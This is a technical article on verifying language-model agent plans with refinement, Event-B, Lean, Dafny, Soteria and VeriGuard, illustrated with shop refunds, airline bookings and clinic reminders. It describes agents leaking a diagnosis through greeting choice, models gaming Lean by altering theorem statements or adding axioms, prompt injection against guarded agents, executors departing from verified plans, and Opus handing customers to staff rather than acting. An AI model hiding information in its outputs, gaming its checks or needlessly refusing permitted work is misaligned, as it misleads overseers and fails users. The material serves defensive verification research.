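At the step *pay*, this reduces to o ∈ damaged, which nothing guarantees. The plan needs another event, Release, for the case where step = pay and *o* is not in *damaged*. Release sets *held* to 0 and moves to *done*. It preserves the plan's three invariants and lowers the variant from 1 to 0.

The obligation lists only the agent's events. A person can approve a refund at any time, so a check that at least one event in the machine is possible would pass even when the agent was stuck.

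With Release added, the agent always has a next step until it finishes, and each step lowers the variant. It therefore reaches *done* in at most two steps, as long as the executor keeps going and every tool call returns. But a plan that refuses every request also reaches *done*. To exclude such a plan, the developer can allow Refuse only when the request breaks the policy at that moment. This is a safety rule, since it forbids unjustified refusals. The rule is not enough alone, because a plan that deadlocks without refusing anyone also satisfies it. Together with the guarantee that the agent reaches *done*, it ensures that a request which satisfies the policy when the agent acts on it ends in a payment.

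### Four greetings and a diagnosis

Suppose a clinic's agent sends appointment reminders by text message. Each patient has one of four diagnoses, and the specification lets the agent open with any of four greetings. A refinement replaces this free choice with a table that assigns a different greeting to each diagnosis:

```
Abstract:  greeting :∈ {"Hello", "Hi", "Good day", "Dear patient"}
Concrete:  greeting := table(diagnosis)
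```

The symbol :∈ means "becomes any member of". The new version is a valid refinement because the specification allowed all of its traces. But anyone who knows the table and sees the patient's phone can infer the diagnosis. If the diagnoses are equally likely, each message reveals log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the most that a choice among four greetings can carry. If the agent sends ten messages and varies the greetings according to some other secret, it can reveal 20 bits, which is enough for any six-digit number (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

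| Rule for the greeting | Possible pairs of diagnosis and greeting | What the greeting reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four, whatever the diagnosis | 16 | Nothing |
| Always "Hello" | 4 | Nothing |
| A different greeting for each diagnosis | 4 | The diagnosis |

The last two rules both refine the first, but only one keeps the secret. "Hello" reveals nothing as long as patients with every diagnosis could have received it, so secrecy depends on which other traces the system has. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. It is a set H of permitted *sets* of traces, and a system M satisfies it if tr(M) ∈ H. If tr(M₁) ∈ H and tr(M₂) ⊆ tr(M₁), then tr(M₂) may or may not be in H.

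A refinement can leak a secret without copying it anywhere. Mantel gives an example with two public events and one secret event, which may happen in any order. A refinement lets one public event happen only after the other public event or the secret one. In the clinic, this might be a rule that the agent sends a leaflet only after the patient asks for it or a test comes back positive. A flatmate who sees the leaflet arrive and knows that the patient never asked for it can infer that the test was positive. Developers often add ordering rules like this when they refine a plan.

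*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2005) calls the problem the Refinement Paradox and cites a 1988 paper by Jacob. *On the refinement of non-interference* (Graham-Cumming and Sanders, 1991) had already described the problem as known. Clarkson and Schneider credit McLean with the first formal treatment of security policies as properties of sets of traces. Treating policies this way explains why the usual preservation argument fails.

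### Refinement that keeps secrets

One solution is to prove that the finished plan satisfies an information-flow rule. The best-known rule is noninterference, which requires that removing all secret inputs does not change the public observations. Mantel objects that developers who check security only at the end may have to throw away a completed design. An agent's plan is easy to replace, but the checker still has to compare different executions.

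Mantel instead proves security once, for the abstract description, and then allows only refinements that preserve it. The proof uses two local conditions. A secret event must lead to a state that looks the same to the observer as the state before it, and states that look the same must allow the same public events and lead to states that again look the same. When a developer removes a possible step, Mantel's refinement operators either remove further steps or put some back to keep both conditions true. In the clinic, the agent would either stop sending unrequested leaflets after a positive test or remain free to send them without a positive test.

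Morgan changes the definition of refinement itself. Alongside the visible and hidden values, he tracks a "shadow", the set of hidden values that are still possible given what the observer has seen. Each outcome of the implementation must have the same values as some outcome of the specification, and its shadow must contain that outcome's shadow. After a freely chosen greeting, the shadow contains all four diagnoses. After a greeting from the table, it contains only one, so Morgan's rule rejects the refinement. The rule would accept a greeting encrypted with a secret key. With the diagnoses and greetings numbered from 0 to 3, the agent can pick a hidden key *k* from the same range and send greeting number (diagnosis + *k*) mod 4, which makes every greeting compatible with every diagnosis.

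Morgan cautiously assumes that an observer knows the program, sees which branch it takes and remembers every earlier visible value, so overwriting a leaked value doesn't make it secret again. But the shadow records only which hidden values are possible, not how likely each one is. Suppose a language model writes "Dear patient" to 95% of patients with one diagnosis and to 5% of patients with any of three others. All four diagnoses remain in the shadow after that greeting, although an observer has learned a lot about which is likely. Morgan left probability to later work. This gap is serious for language models because their choice of words can depend on anything in their input.

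A simpler approach is to write a specification that leaves no free choice in what the observer sees. Clarkson and Schneider discuss observational determinism, which requires any two executions that look the same to the observer at the start to keep looking the same. Ordinary refinement preserves this condition, because removing traces can't break a condition that holds for every pair of them. "Always say Hello" satisfies it, but the original free choice among four greetings doesn't. For messages with more varied wording, the safest design is to withhold the diagnosis from the model that writes them.

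A refinement may still give an observer new things to observe. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021) covers steps that add state variables or side channels, and requires that no step give an observer knowledge that the abstract model did not already allow. For example, if the agent makes an extra look-up for patients with one diagnosis, their reminders may arrive later, and an observer could infer the diagnosis from the delay. An abstract model without clocks can't represent that delay.

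### Abstract plans that no tool can carry out

A top-down planner has to choose an abstract plan before it knows whether the tools can carry it out. Suppose a customer's lamp arrived broken and she needs another within five days. The abstract plan is to cancel the old order and ship a replacement. This plan is correct if shipping works as the abstract description assumes. But if no courier delivers glass to her address that quickly, the plan has no concrete refinement, and an agent that has already cancelled the order has left her worse off.

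*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) identifies a condition that prevents this. An abstraction has the property if, whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one without returning to a more abstract level. The paper also gives syntactic conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check in polynomial time. If the task is possible, a planner with such an abstraction can safely commit to its first abstract plan. It can't yet safely execute the first concrete step, because it may have to try several refinements of that plan.

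In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang call the downward refinement property a strong requirement that practical problems often don't meet. They model how much search is needed using the probability that an abstract plan is refinable. If that probability is 20% for each plan independently, a planner must try five plans on average to find one that works. If an agent takes an irreversible action based on its first plan, that plan has only a 20% chance of working.

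*Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, by Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, also gives a guarantee in the opposite direction. In their planner, AbTweak, every concrete solution has an abstract solution with a similar structure, so if the planner finds that no abstract plan exists, it can stop without searching the details. An agent with this guarantee could tell the customer early that it can't help, but it couldn't promise her a lamp just because it had found an abstract plan.

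Marthi, Russell and Wolfe give a way to determine when a planner has enough information to commit. A high-level action such as "ship a replacement" has several refinements, so they describe it by the set of states that at least one refinement can reach. They call this semantics "angelic" because the agent picks the refinement that suits it best. Since the exact set may be hard to compute, they use a lower approximation, which contains only states the agent can certainly reach, and an upper approximation, which contains every state it can reach and possibly others.

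Suppose the lower approximation for shipping contains delivery in 4 days, and the upper one contains delivery in 2, 4 or 9 days:

| Deadline | Which approximation meets it | What the planner can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Both | Commit, because some refinement works |
| 3 days | Only the upper one | Work out more details first |
| 1 day | Neither | Discard the plan |

High-level solutions defined this way automatically have the downward refinement property, and Marthi and colleagues give a sound and complete planning algorithm based on them. But the angelic reading applies only to the agent's own choices, such as which courier to use. If "4 days" is only the courier's best case, it doesn't belong in the lower approximation.

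*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024), by Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, compares two whole descriptions of a domain, one abstract and one detailed. Both are theories in the situation calculus, a logic in which each situation results from a sequence of actions. A mapping translates every high-level action into a program of low-level actions, so "ship" might become "choose a courier, book it and hand over the parcel". The abstraction is sound if every case the detailed theory allows has a matching case in the abstract theory. When it is sound and the abstract theory proves that a plan works, some sequence of low-level actions will carry out the plan.

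The abstraction is complete if every case in the abstract theory has a match in the detailed one. In matching cases, a high-level action is possible exactly when some execution of its low-level program can finish. Completeness keeps a planner from pursuing plans that could never work, but it doesn't justify committing to a plan. One of the paper's examples is complete but not sound, because the detailed theory leaves open whether a fact is true at the start, while the abstract theory has no case in which it is true. In the shop, the abstract description might include only cases where a replacement lamp is in stock, while the detailed one also allows for cases where none is. An agent that relied on the abstract description could cancel the customer's order and then find that there is no replacement.

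## Producing and checking plans at run time

An agent that handles refund requests can't derive each plan from the specification by refinement while the customer waits. A customer will wait a few seconds for an answer, perhaps a minute. Event-B Agent, in which a language model builds an Event-B model through successive refinements, takes 74 minutes per system on average.

Developers usually do the slow work before the agent goes into service. They write the specification and the tool contracts, and they refine and prove the standard procedures. When a request arrives, the agent combines proved procedures into a plan, and a checker examines only the combination. Because the order number is an arbitrary value in the proof, the same proof holds for every customer's order.

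### Refining a model ahead of time

*Event-B Agent* starts from a list of requirements in English and works in three stages:

1. **Planning.** A language model spreads the requirements over several refinement steps and proposes gluing invariants between them, still in English.
2. **Writing.** For each step, the language model writes an Event-B model in a fixed format that rules out most syntax errors, and rewrites it until it compiles.
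3. **Repair.** The model checker ProB looks for a state that violates an invariant, within limits that the language model suggests. Rodin then generates the proof obligations and its provers try to discharge them. If one fails, the language model picks a repair from a library of small edits, such as strengthening a guard.

After every edit to the model, Rodin replays all the proofs, so a repair can't silently break an earlier one.

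One of the test systems searches a list *f* of *n* numbers for the smallest. The abstract model says only that the search stops at a position *j* where f(j) is the minimum. The refined model reads the list from left to right, with *i* as the next position to read. Its gluing invariant is

searching ∧ 1 ≤ i ≤ n ⇒ j ∈ 0..(i − 1) ∧ f(j) = min f[0..(i − 1)]

While the search continues, *j* is the best position among those already read. When *i* reaches *n*, *j* is the best position in the whole list, as the abstract model requires. One obligation failed because the prover checked a step from i = 0 to i = 1, which can't happen in a search that starts at 1. The language model fixed this by adding the guard 1 ≤ i, which is harmless here because it is always true. But in the refund plan, a stronger guard on the clerk's event would have hidden a real race condition.

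The tests used GPT-5 on 27 systems with an average of 182 obligations each. The provers discharged 97.86% of the obligations in the final models, compared with 89.20% when GPT-5 wrote the model once and Rodin's automatic provers attempted the proofs. That leaves about four unproved obligations in an average system, and a certificate requires every obligation to be proved. The rate was lower for obligations that link one refinement to the next, at 92.56% overall and 82.13% for the nine most complex systems. If one of these fails, a property proved for the abstract model may not hold for the final one.

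*Event-B Agent* also measures what refinement and guided repair each contribute. A requirement counts as fulfilled if the model includes it and the provers discharge every proof obligation attached to it.

| Version | All obligations discharged | Refinement obligations discharged | Requirements fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.59% | none to prove | 77.01% |
| Refinement only | 96.50% | 67.69% | 83.50% |
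| Guided repair only | 96.93% | none to prove | 86.65% |
| Both | 97.86% | 92.56% | 93.79% |

The last column is the most informative, because a model can raise its share of discharged obligations by leaving out difficult requirements. Refinement helped most on complex systems, where the full version fulfilled 93.73% of requirements, against 75.48% for guided repair without refinement. On the nine simplest systems, the version without refinement did slightly better. A plan with five tool calls may therefore not need several layers, but a specification of everything a shop's agent is allowed to do probably does.

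About 19% of the successful repairs changed the model and the proof together, for example by adding a fact to the model as an axiom. The provers check every inference but accept axioms without proof. *Event-B Agent* argues that the repair rules can't make the result unsound, since the provers check everything, but this argument doesn't cover false axioms. In a model of the refund agent, the axiom "every order is damaged" would immediately discharge the obligation about damaged goods. Someone should read every axiom in the finished model before an agent relies on it.

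### Planners proved for every problem in a domain

Developers can also prove that the program that produces the plans is correct. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol write such a program for each of 13 standard planning domains. In one domain, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. The program makes him pick up every spanner he passes and use a different one for each nut, however long the path is.

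The language model then had to prove a theorem about its program, called *solve*, in the proof assistant Lean:

for every valid starting state s and goal g, each action in solve(s, g) is applicable when its turn comes, and the last one leaves a state that satisfies g

"Valid" rules out unsolvable cases, such as a path with fewer spanners than nuts. Lean accepted proofs for 12 of the 13 domains, and writing the program and its proof took 9 to 54 minutes per domain. For seven domains, the language model wrote the whole proof and corrected it in at most three further attempts. The other five needed a proof sketch made of smaller lemmas, which the language model repaired one at a time. The language model found no proof for the Transport domain, although its program solved every test problem in that domain.

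With such a theorem, nothing remains to prove at run time, because the program's output is correct for any valid problem. But Stein and colleagues themselves supplied the definition of a valid problem, the state invariants, and a strategy that already worked. Their planner also knows the complete starting state, and every action has exactly one result. A refund agent, by contrast, doesn't know the total refunded until it looks, and a payment may time out. The theorem also doesn't cover any safety policy beyond the actions' preconditions. A developer could add "and every state along the way satisfies the policy" to the theorem, but the language model would then have more to prove.

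Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a file without proving the intended theorem, for instance by changing the theorem's statement or assuming an extra axiom. Stein and colleagues therefore reject code that redefines notation, require the theorem to be stated word for word, allow only Lean's standard axioms, and recheck the finished file from scratch. Anyone who lets a language model write a certificate's proofs needs similar checks, because the trusted checker only establishes that a proof is valid for the statement it is given.

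### How Soteria checks a new plan

Most requests to an agent don't fit a domain that somebody has already solved completely. Soteria lets a language model write a new plan for each request and proves that the plan meets a safety specification before the first tool call. Writing the specification is the slow part. He et al. spent a few hours on it for each of three benchmarks, starting from a language model's draft, and ended up with 24, 33 and 41 rules.

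The planner writes each plan as a state machine with guards. In simplified notation, the faulty airline plan, which never checks for flown flights, looks like this:

```
LOOKUP        resv := get_reservation(rid)
              go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs := hours_since(resv.created_at, now)
              go to CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hrs ≤ 24 go to DO_CANCEL
              else go to NOT_PERMITTED
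DO_CANCEL     cancel(rid, reason)
              go to DONE
```

DONE and NOT_PERMITTED are final states. Soteria can't try every possible booking, so it carries a formula through the plan instead. The symbolic state Σ(s) describes everything that is known whenever the plan is in state *s*. A transition from *s* to *t* adds its guard and the postcondition of its tool call:

Σ(t) = Σ(s) ∧ guard ∧ postcondition

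If several transitions lead to the same state, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". At CHECK_RULES, the formula states that *resv* and *hrs* satisfy the contracts of the two tools that produced them. At DO_CANCEL, the formula also contains hrs ≤ 24.

Soteria passes three kinds of proof obligation to Dafny:

| Check | Obligation | In the airline plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tool contracts | Σ(s) ∧ guard ⇒ the tool's precondition | What is known at DO_CANCEL must imply the precondition of the cancellation tool. |
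| Progress | Σ(s) is satisfiable, and Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, where the gᵢ are the guards that lead out of s | The guards hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24 cover every booking. |
| Policy | Every path to a final state obeys every rule | The rule on flown flights must hold at DONE and at NOT_PERMITTED. |

If the planner had written hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, the plan would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old, and the progress check would fail. The same check partly protects against contradictory tool contracts, which make Σ(s) unsatisfiable and so cause Soteria to reject the plan.

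### The assertion that fails

The policy check needs a record of the past, which the plan's own variables don't hold. Soteria adds history variables that exist only in the proof, known as ghost state. They consist of a step counter, a log of calls for each tool that a rule mentions, and a map that lists which tools' results went into each variable. The rule on flown flights then becomes an assertion about two logs, which Dafny has to prove at every final state:

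```
for all i with 0 ≤ i < |cancels|
  there is a j with 0 ≤ j < |flown_checks| such that
    flown_checks[j].step   < cancels[i].step
    flown_checks[j].rid    = cancels[i].rid
    flown_checks[j].result = true
```

On the path to DONE, the plan looks up the reservation at step 0, computes the hours at step 1 and cancels at step 2. The log *cancels* has one entry and *flown_checks* has none. For i = 0, the assertion requires a number *j* with 0 ≤ j < 0, which doesn't exist. Dafny reports the failed assertion, and Soteria sends the planner a diagnosis identifying the broken rule. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the assertion holds trivially because *cancels* is empty.

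Suppose the planner's first repair only inserts the call `ok := no_flown(rid)` after the look-up. The log now has an entry for the right reservation at step 1, before the cancellation at step 3. The proof still fails on the last line because the tool's contract allows `ok` to be false. The plan passes only if it also goes to `NOT_PERMITTED` when `ok` is false. A test that checked only whether the call was present would have accepted the first repair.

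The map of variables is less precise than the logs. One airline rule requires a refund amount to come from a look-up of the same reservation. But the map, as He and colleagues define it, records only that a value came from the look-up tool, not which call produced it. Suppose a plan looks up reservations A and B, then uses the amount from B for a refund on A. The check passes because the plan looked up A and the amount came from a look-up. To catch this error, a further rule must require the refund to equal the amount in A's record.

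### What the proof assumes

He and colleagues state three assumptions:

- Every tool satisfies its contract.
- Where the plan asks a language model for a judgement, the answer meets a condition written into the plan. For example, a step that chooses flights must return at least one, each with enough seats for the passengers. The proof takes this for granted, and Soteria tests the answer when it arrives. If repeated attempts fail the test, execution stops.
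- The plan has no cycles. Soteria rejects any plan that can return to an earlier state, so a planner can't write "look again until the payment clears".

Soteria's contracts are also limited in form, because they relate a tool's inputs to its outputs and can't specify what other people may change in the meantime. For the refund plan that relied on a cached total, a Soteria rule might require a look-up that shows enough money left before every refund. The plan obeys that rule on every path, so it would pass. But a clerk's refund between the look-up and the payment isn't one of the agent's calls, so it appears neither in the ghost logs nor in the trace that the monitor checks. To prevent the overpayment, the shop still needs either the reservation or the tool that rechecks the total as it pays.

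### Libraries of proved sub-plans

A planner that has to write out every step of a cancellation, a refund and a new booking makes more mistakes than one that can call each as a unit. Soteria stores standard procedures as sub-plans, each with its own precondition and postcondition, and proves them ahead of time. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner writes a short plan that calls the cancellation and refund sub-plans and specifies what to do if either ends in a refusal. The checker treats each sub-plan as a tool and does not examine its steps.

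He and colleagues tested this on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini:

| | Single plan | With sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of states | 11 | 8 |
| Planning turns that ended with a verified plan | 38 of 60 | 65 of 68 |
| Verified at the first attempt | 23.3% | 48.5% |

Sub-plans also changed the type of failure. Without them, many plans kept breaking the same rule on every retry, because fixing the violation required a new design. Most of the failures that remained with sub-plans were syntax or compilation errors, which a retry can usually correct.

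Treating a sub-plan as a tool is safe only if its contract includes everything that a later step depends on. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, translate each robot program into a finite automaton and check it against safety rules with a model checker. They claim a stronger result, a theorem that verified plans can follow one another in any order, provided that the step from one plan to the next never turns an acceptable history into a violation.

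The theorem is wrong for rules that depend on what happened earlier. For example, two plans that each make one payment both obey the rule "pay at most once". The step between them involves no payment, so the theorem's conditions hold, but running one plan after the other results in two payments. The error in the proof is that it treats the second plan as if nothing had happened before it started.

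The result does hold for rules that relate only neighbouring steps, such as "stop as soon as a pedestrian appears". For other rules, the contract must include the relevant history. If the refund sub-plan requires refunded + a ≤ paid, the parent plan's proof must establish this again before the second call. After one refund of 80 on an order of 120, a second refund of 80 would need 160 ≤ 120, so the proof correctly fails. Soteria's plan check appears to have the same weakness, because it proves each sub-plan separately and uses only the contract when checking the parent. Its run-time monitor evaluates the whole trace, so it would still stop the second payment if the specification limits the total.

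Yang and colleagues also improve the planner by fine-tuning the language model on plans that passed verification, without human labels. They report a 30% increase in the probability that a new plan meets its specification. The proof requirements stay the same, but a planner that fails less often spends less time on retries.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues compared Soteria with four alternatives on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming jobs. One alternative was an agent that just had the policy in its prompt. Another used a language model to judge each call, and the other two were monitors that check calls against rules. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table gives the results for the weakest and strongest of the four language models in the airline test,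 with costs in dollars per task.

| Tasks | Model | Best alternative | Soteria | Cost with policy in prompt only | Cost with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 0.318 | 0.796 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 20.2% | 35.1% | 0.036 | 0.154 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 90.4% | 0.370 | 0.640 |
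| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6% | 18.6% | 0.972 | 0.431 |

With Soteria, no agent broke any of the rules in the specification. Soteria blocks exactly those calls that would break a rule, and the evaluation used the same rules to count violations. He and colleagues also corrected and added some rules while they audited the results. The result shows that the enforcement works as designed, but it provides no evidence about harms that the rules leave out.

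The higher success rates are more informative, since blocking calls doesn't complete any tasks. Much of Opus's gain in the retail tasks came from getting it to act. With only the policy in its prompt, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It called the expected tool for changing an order in 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% when it had a plan that named the tool and its arguments.

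Without enforcement, Opus finished 30.2% of Toolathlon tasks, but most of these runs broke a rule, such as the one that requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. It finished only 11.6% of tasks without breaking a rule. With Soteria enforcing the rules, it finished 18.6%. That is an improvement if all the rules matter, but if some are needlessly strict, enforcement also prevented useful work.

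The comparison for GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks is also weaker than the table suggests. He and colleagues repeated that test five times, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had no violations in any run, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

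Soteria costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan at each turn. On the airline tasks, the planner's delay was acceptable, with a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the language model, and under 8 seconds in 99% of turns. On Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria cost less than the agent without enforcement because it wasted fewer steps.

### The proof and the monitor compared

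He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, which shows what the proof contributes.

| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With proof | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With proof and sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With proof, sub-plans and monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

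Proving the plan removed only three violations for each model. Adding sub-plans made little difference, and violations rose by two for GPT-5.4-mini. The monitor removed all the remaining violations and also raised task success the most, because tasks no longer failed over a broken rule.

The proofs may still have been correct, because the language model that carries out a plan (the executor) may depart from it. In the version with proof and sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 10 of the 50 tasks. In the separate test of sub-plans, only 3 of 68 planning turns ended without a verified plan. If planning went equally well in both tests, the executor must have departed from a verified plan in most of those ten tasks. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the plan's next steps.

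The proof can still catch dead ends and omissions that the monitor can't. The monitor checks only the calls made so far, so it can't determine whether a permitted call leads to a dead end. It also can't block an omission. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, for example, the agent violates the rule by stopping too early, and there is no call to block. Soteria proves before the run starts that every successful path includes this read, and checks at the end of the run that it took place.

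### Verified policy code in VeriGuard

If the monitor does most of the work, it makes sense to prove the monitor. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model translate a safety request in English into a Python function that allows or denies an action, together with a precondition and a postcondition for that function. The language model first lists ambiguities for the user to resolve. It then writes tests and corrects the function until they pass. Finally Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove the Hoare triple

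{precondition} policy function {postcondition}

and returns an error trace if it fails. All this happens before the agent is in use. At run time, the function examines each action the agent proposes, with no further proof. VeriGuard thus proves nothing about plans, and an agent with a verified policy function can still work its way into a dead end.

The main gap is between the agent and the function. A language model extracts the function's arguments, such as an amount and an order number, from the agent's text. Suppose the function correctly denies every unapproved refund above 50. If the language model reads "refund 80" as 8, the function allows the payment, even though Nagini's proof remains valid. Soteria's monitor avoids this problem by taking its arguments directly from the tool call.

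It is also hard to find a measured benefit from the proof. On a benchmark of attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, VeriGuard reduced the attackers' success rate to 0% with all four language models. A simpler guard, in which a language model read the same policy and judged each action, did the same. In the ablation, writing the policy function reduced the average attack success rate from 53.5% to 9.97%, and later steps reduced it to 0% before Nagini was used. The proof may still prevent errors that these attacks didn't trigger.

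VeriGuard did let agents complete more of their legitimate tasks than the simpler guard, 63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even this may owe little to verification. Miculicich and colleagues tried several responses to a violation, and the choice had a large effect:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
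| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

VeriGuard's main result, 63.3%, comes from the last response. When VeriGuard only blocked actions, agents completed about as many tasks as they did with the simpler guard. When it asked for a new plan without blocking anything, it left the decision to the agent, and some agents did what the attacker wanted.

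### When the proof fails or time runs out

Sometimes the planner does not produce a verified plan in the time the customer is willing to wait. The system's designer has to decide beforehand what the agent does in that case, because the proof does not cover actions the agent improvises.

Soteria retries a failed plan up to eight times and gives Dafny 10 seconds per state. A plan with eight states could therefore take 80 seconds per attempt, or 12 minutes for all nine attempts. The measured times were far below this, but a system that talks to customers should also limit the total time. The number of retries should depend on the type of failure. A missing bracket is worth another attempt, but a planner that has broken the same rule three times probably needs a different approach. If Dafny ran out of time, the plan may be correct, so splitting it into smaller sub-plans may help more than changing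 what it does.

The checker can often verify a simpler plan when it can't verify the full one. Suppose a customer wants refunds on three orders and the checker can't verify a plan for all three. The agent can submit a plan for one order at a time, or one that only looks up the orders and drafts a reply. Most rules in a policy like the shop's restrict calls that change something, so there is little to prove about a plan without such calls. The simpler plan may also refuse in more cases than the policy requires. It must still cover every result a tool can return, and the reply has to tell the customer what the agent didn't do.

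The agent can also hand the case to a person, ideally with the failed obligation written out as a trace. "A clerk could refund 60 between these two steps" is much easier to judge than a formula. If the person approves the plan anyway, the record should show a human decision in place of a proof. The volume of cases limits how often this is practical. If 3 plans in 68 stay unverified, as in Soteria's test with sub-plans, the airline agent that makes 100,000 booking changes a day would send more than 4,000 of them to staff.

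An agent can safely refuse if it hasn't done anything yet, which is a good reason to finish the proof before the first call. Stopping halfway through a task may be the worst choice. For example, if the agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but hasn't booked the new one, stopping leaves the customer without a flight.

The last possibility is to run an unproved plan under a monitor, as Soteria does when its retries run out. It runs the plan for which Dafny proved the most and warns the executor which rules remain unproved. The monitor still blocks every call that would break a rule, so the agent stays within the specification. But the plan has no certificate, and nobody knows whether it can be completed.

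Rebooking a flight shows the difference. The airline's rules require every payment method to come from the customer's profile. Suppose an unproved plan cancels the old reservation and then pays for the new one with a card that isn't in the profile. The monitor allows the cancellation and then blocks the payment, so no rule is broken but the customer is left without a flight.

A proof prevents this only if someone has stated the right goal. Rules about single calls would also accept a plan that cancels the reservation, checks the card, and then stops. The whole plan needs a postcondition that either the customer has the new flight or the old reservation is unchanged. A plan that cancels first can't guarantee this, because the card may fail the check, so the planner has to move the check ahead of the cancellation. Even then, the booking may fail, for instance if someone else takes the last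 seat. If the tools allow it, the safest order is to book the new flight before cancelling the old one. The postcondition must then also allow the customer to hold both, briefly or even permanently.

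## Learned components whose judgements the proof depends on

The refund plan may pay only if the goods are damaged, and none of the shop's tools can look that up. In an LLM agent, a trained model usually judges the damage from a photograph. Such a model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training and nobody has proved that it meets a specification. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of ways to supervise learned perception in safety-critical machines, warns against trusting such outputs blindly. An agent can contain many learned components, but the proof of a plan depends on only some of them.

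### The any-value test

Suppose a plan contains the step y := model(x), and the answer *y* belongs to a type T, such as "yes or no" or "a whole number". To find out whether the proof depends on the model, replace this step with

y :∈ T

so that *y* may become any member of T, and prove the plan again. If every obligation still holds, the model can't make the plan unsafe under its specification, however bad its answers are.

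This follows from the definition of refinement. Whatever the model returns lies in T, so "ask the model" refines "choose any member of T". Because refinement is monotonic, the plan with the model refines the plan with the free choice, and a safety proof for the plan with the free choice also applies to the plan with the model. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it still holds after an upgrade to a new model, and even if an attacker controls the answers.

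The test applies only if software enforces the type, for example by rejecting "probably" where the plan expects yes or no, and the plan has a branch for the case where no answer arrives. The model must also do nothing except return a value, since a model that can call tools may change more than *y*. The test covers only properties of single traces, which leaves out secrecy. For example, the free choice among the clinic's four greetings passes, although a model could reveal the diagnosis through the greeting it picks.

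### Components that pass

The proof does not depend on a plan generator's judgement, because the checker proves or rejects any plan the generator returns. A learned search heuristic, which estimates which partial plan to extend next, affects how long the search takes and which plan it finds first, but the checker examines that plan too. The proof does not depend on a proof finder's judgement either, provided the checker also fixes the theorem and the permitted axioms, as Stein and colleagues did in Lean. The proof does depend on a model that translates the policy into logic, because if that model returned an arbitrary formula, the checker would judge every plan against it.

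Many components inside a plan pass too. If a language model picks one of three couriers and the plan is safe with each of them, a poor choice can only waste time or money. A model can also choose the size of a goodwill refund on damaged goods, as long as the gateway checks the amount when it pays. For every positive whole number *a* that the model returns, the guards ensure refunded + a ≤ paid and require an approval above 50. The model could give every such customer as much as these guards allow without breaking the policy.

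A classifier that can only block an action always passes. If the specification allows the action under the guard G, and the plan requires both G and a favourable verdict, the obligation is

given G ∧ verdict = yes, show G

which is true for any verdict. If the plan instead accepts a favourable verdict in place of G, the obligation fails. The same classifier can therefore be harmless in one plan and dangerous in another. A classifier that blocks everything is safe but useless, so the developer still has to measure how often it blocks legitimate requests.

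### Components that fail

When the test fails, the failed obligation identifies what the component has to get right. The table applies the test to six common uses.

| Learned component | Obligation that fails | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads an amount or name from free text | The payment matches the customer's request. | Take the value from a record, or have the customer confirm it. |
| Judges that goods are damaged | The order belongs to the set *damaged*. | Have a person inspect the goods, or cap the refunds that rest on the verdict alone. |
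| Judges that a message is not sensitive | Private data never leaves the company. | Restrict data by its source, and use the classifier only to block. |
| Decides from a camera image whether a predicate is true | The recorded fact matches the world. | Read the fact from a record or a simpler sensor, or bound the error and leave a margin. |
| Predicts the effects of tools, in place of contracts | Each later precondition holds. | Use the predictions to search for a plan, and prove the plan from contracts. |
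| Moves a robot, as one action in a plan | The action's postcondition and frame condition hold. | Check the result, plan for failure, and confine the motion. |

Misreading an amount has limited consequences. If a customer asks for a refund of 80 and the model reads 8, the agent refunds too little but stays within the shop's standing policy. It violates the obligation set by the request, which allows a refund of exactly 80 or none. A form with a field for the amount avoids the problem. So does a confirmation message, provided that ordinary code fills in the figure from the pending tool call. If a language model writes the message, it may show 80 while the call contains 8.

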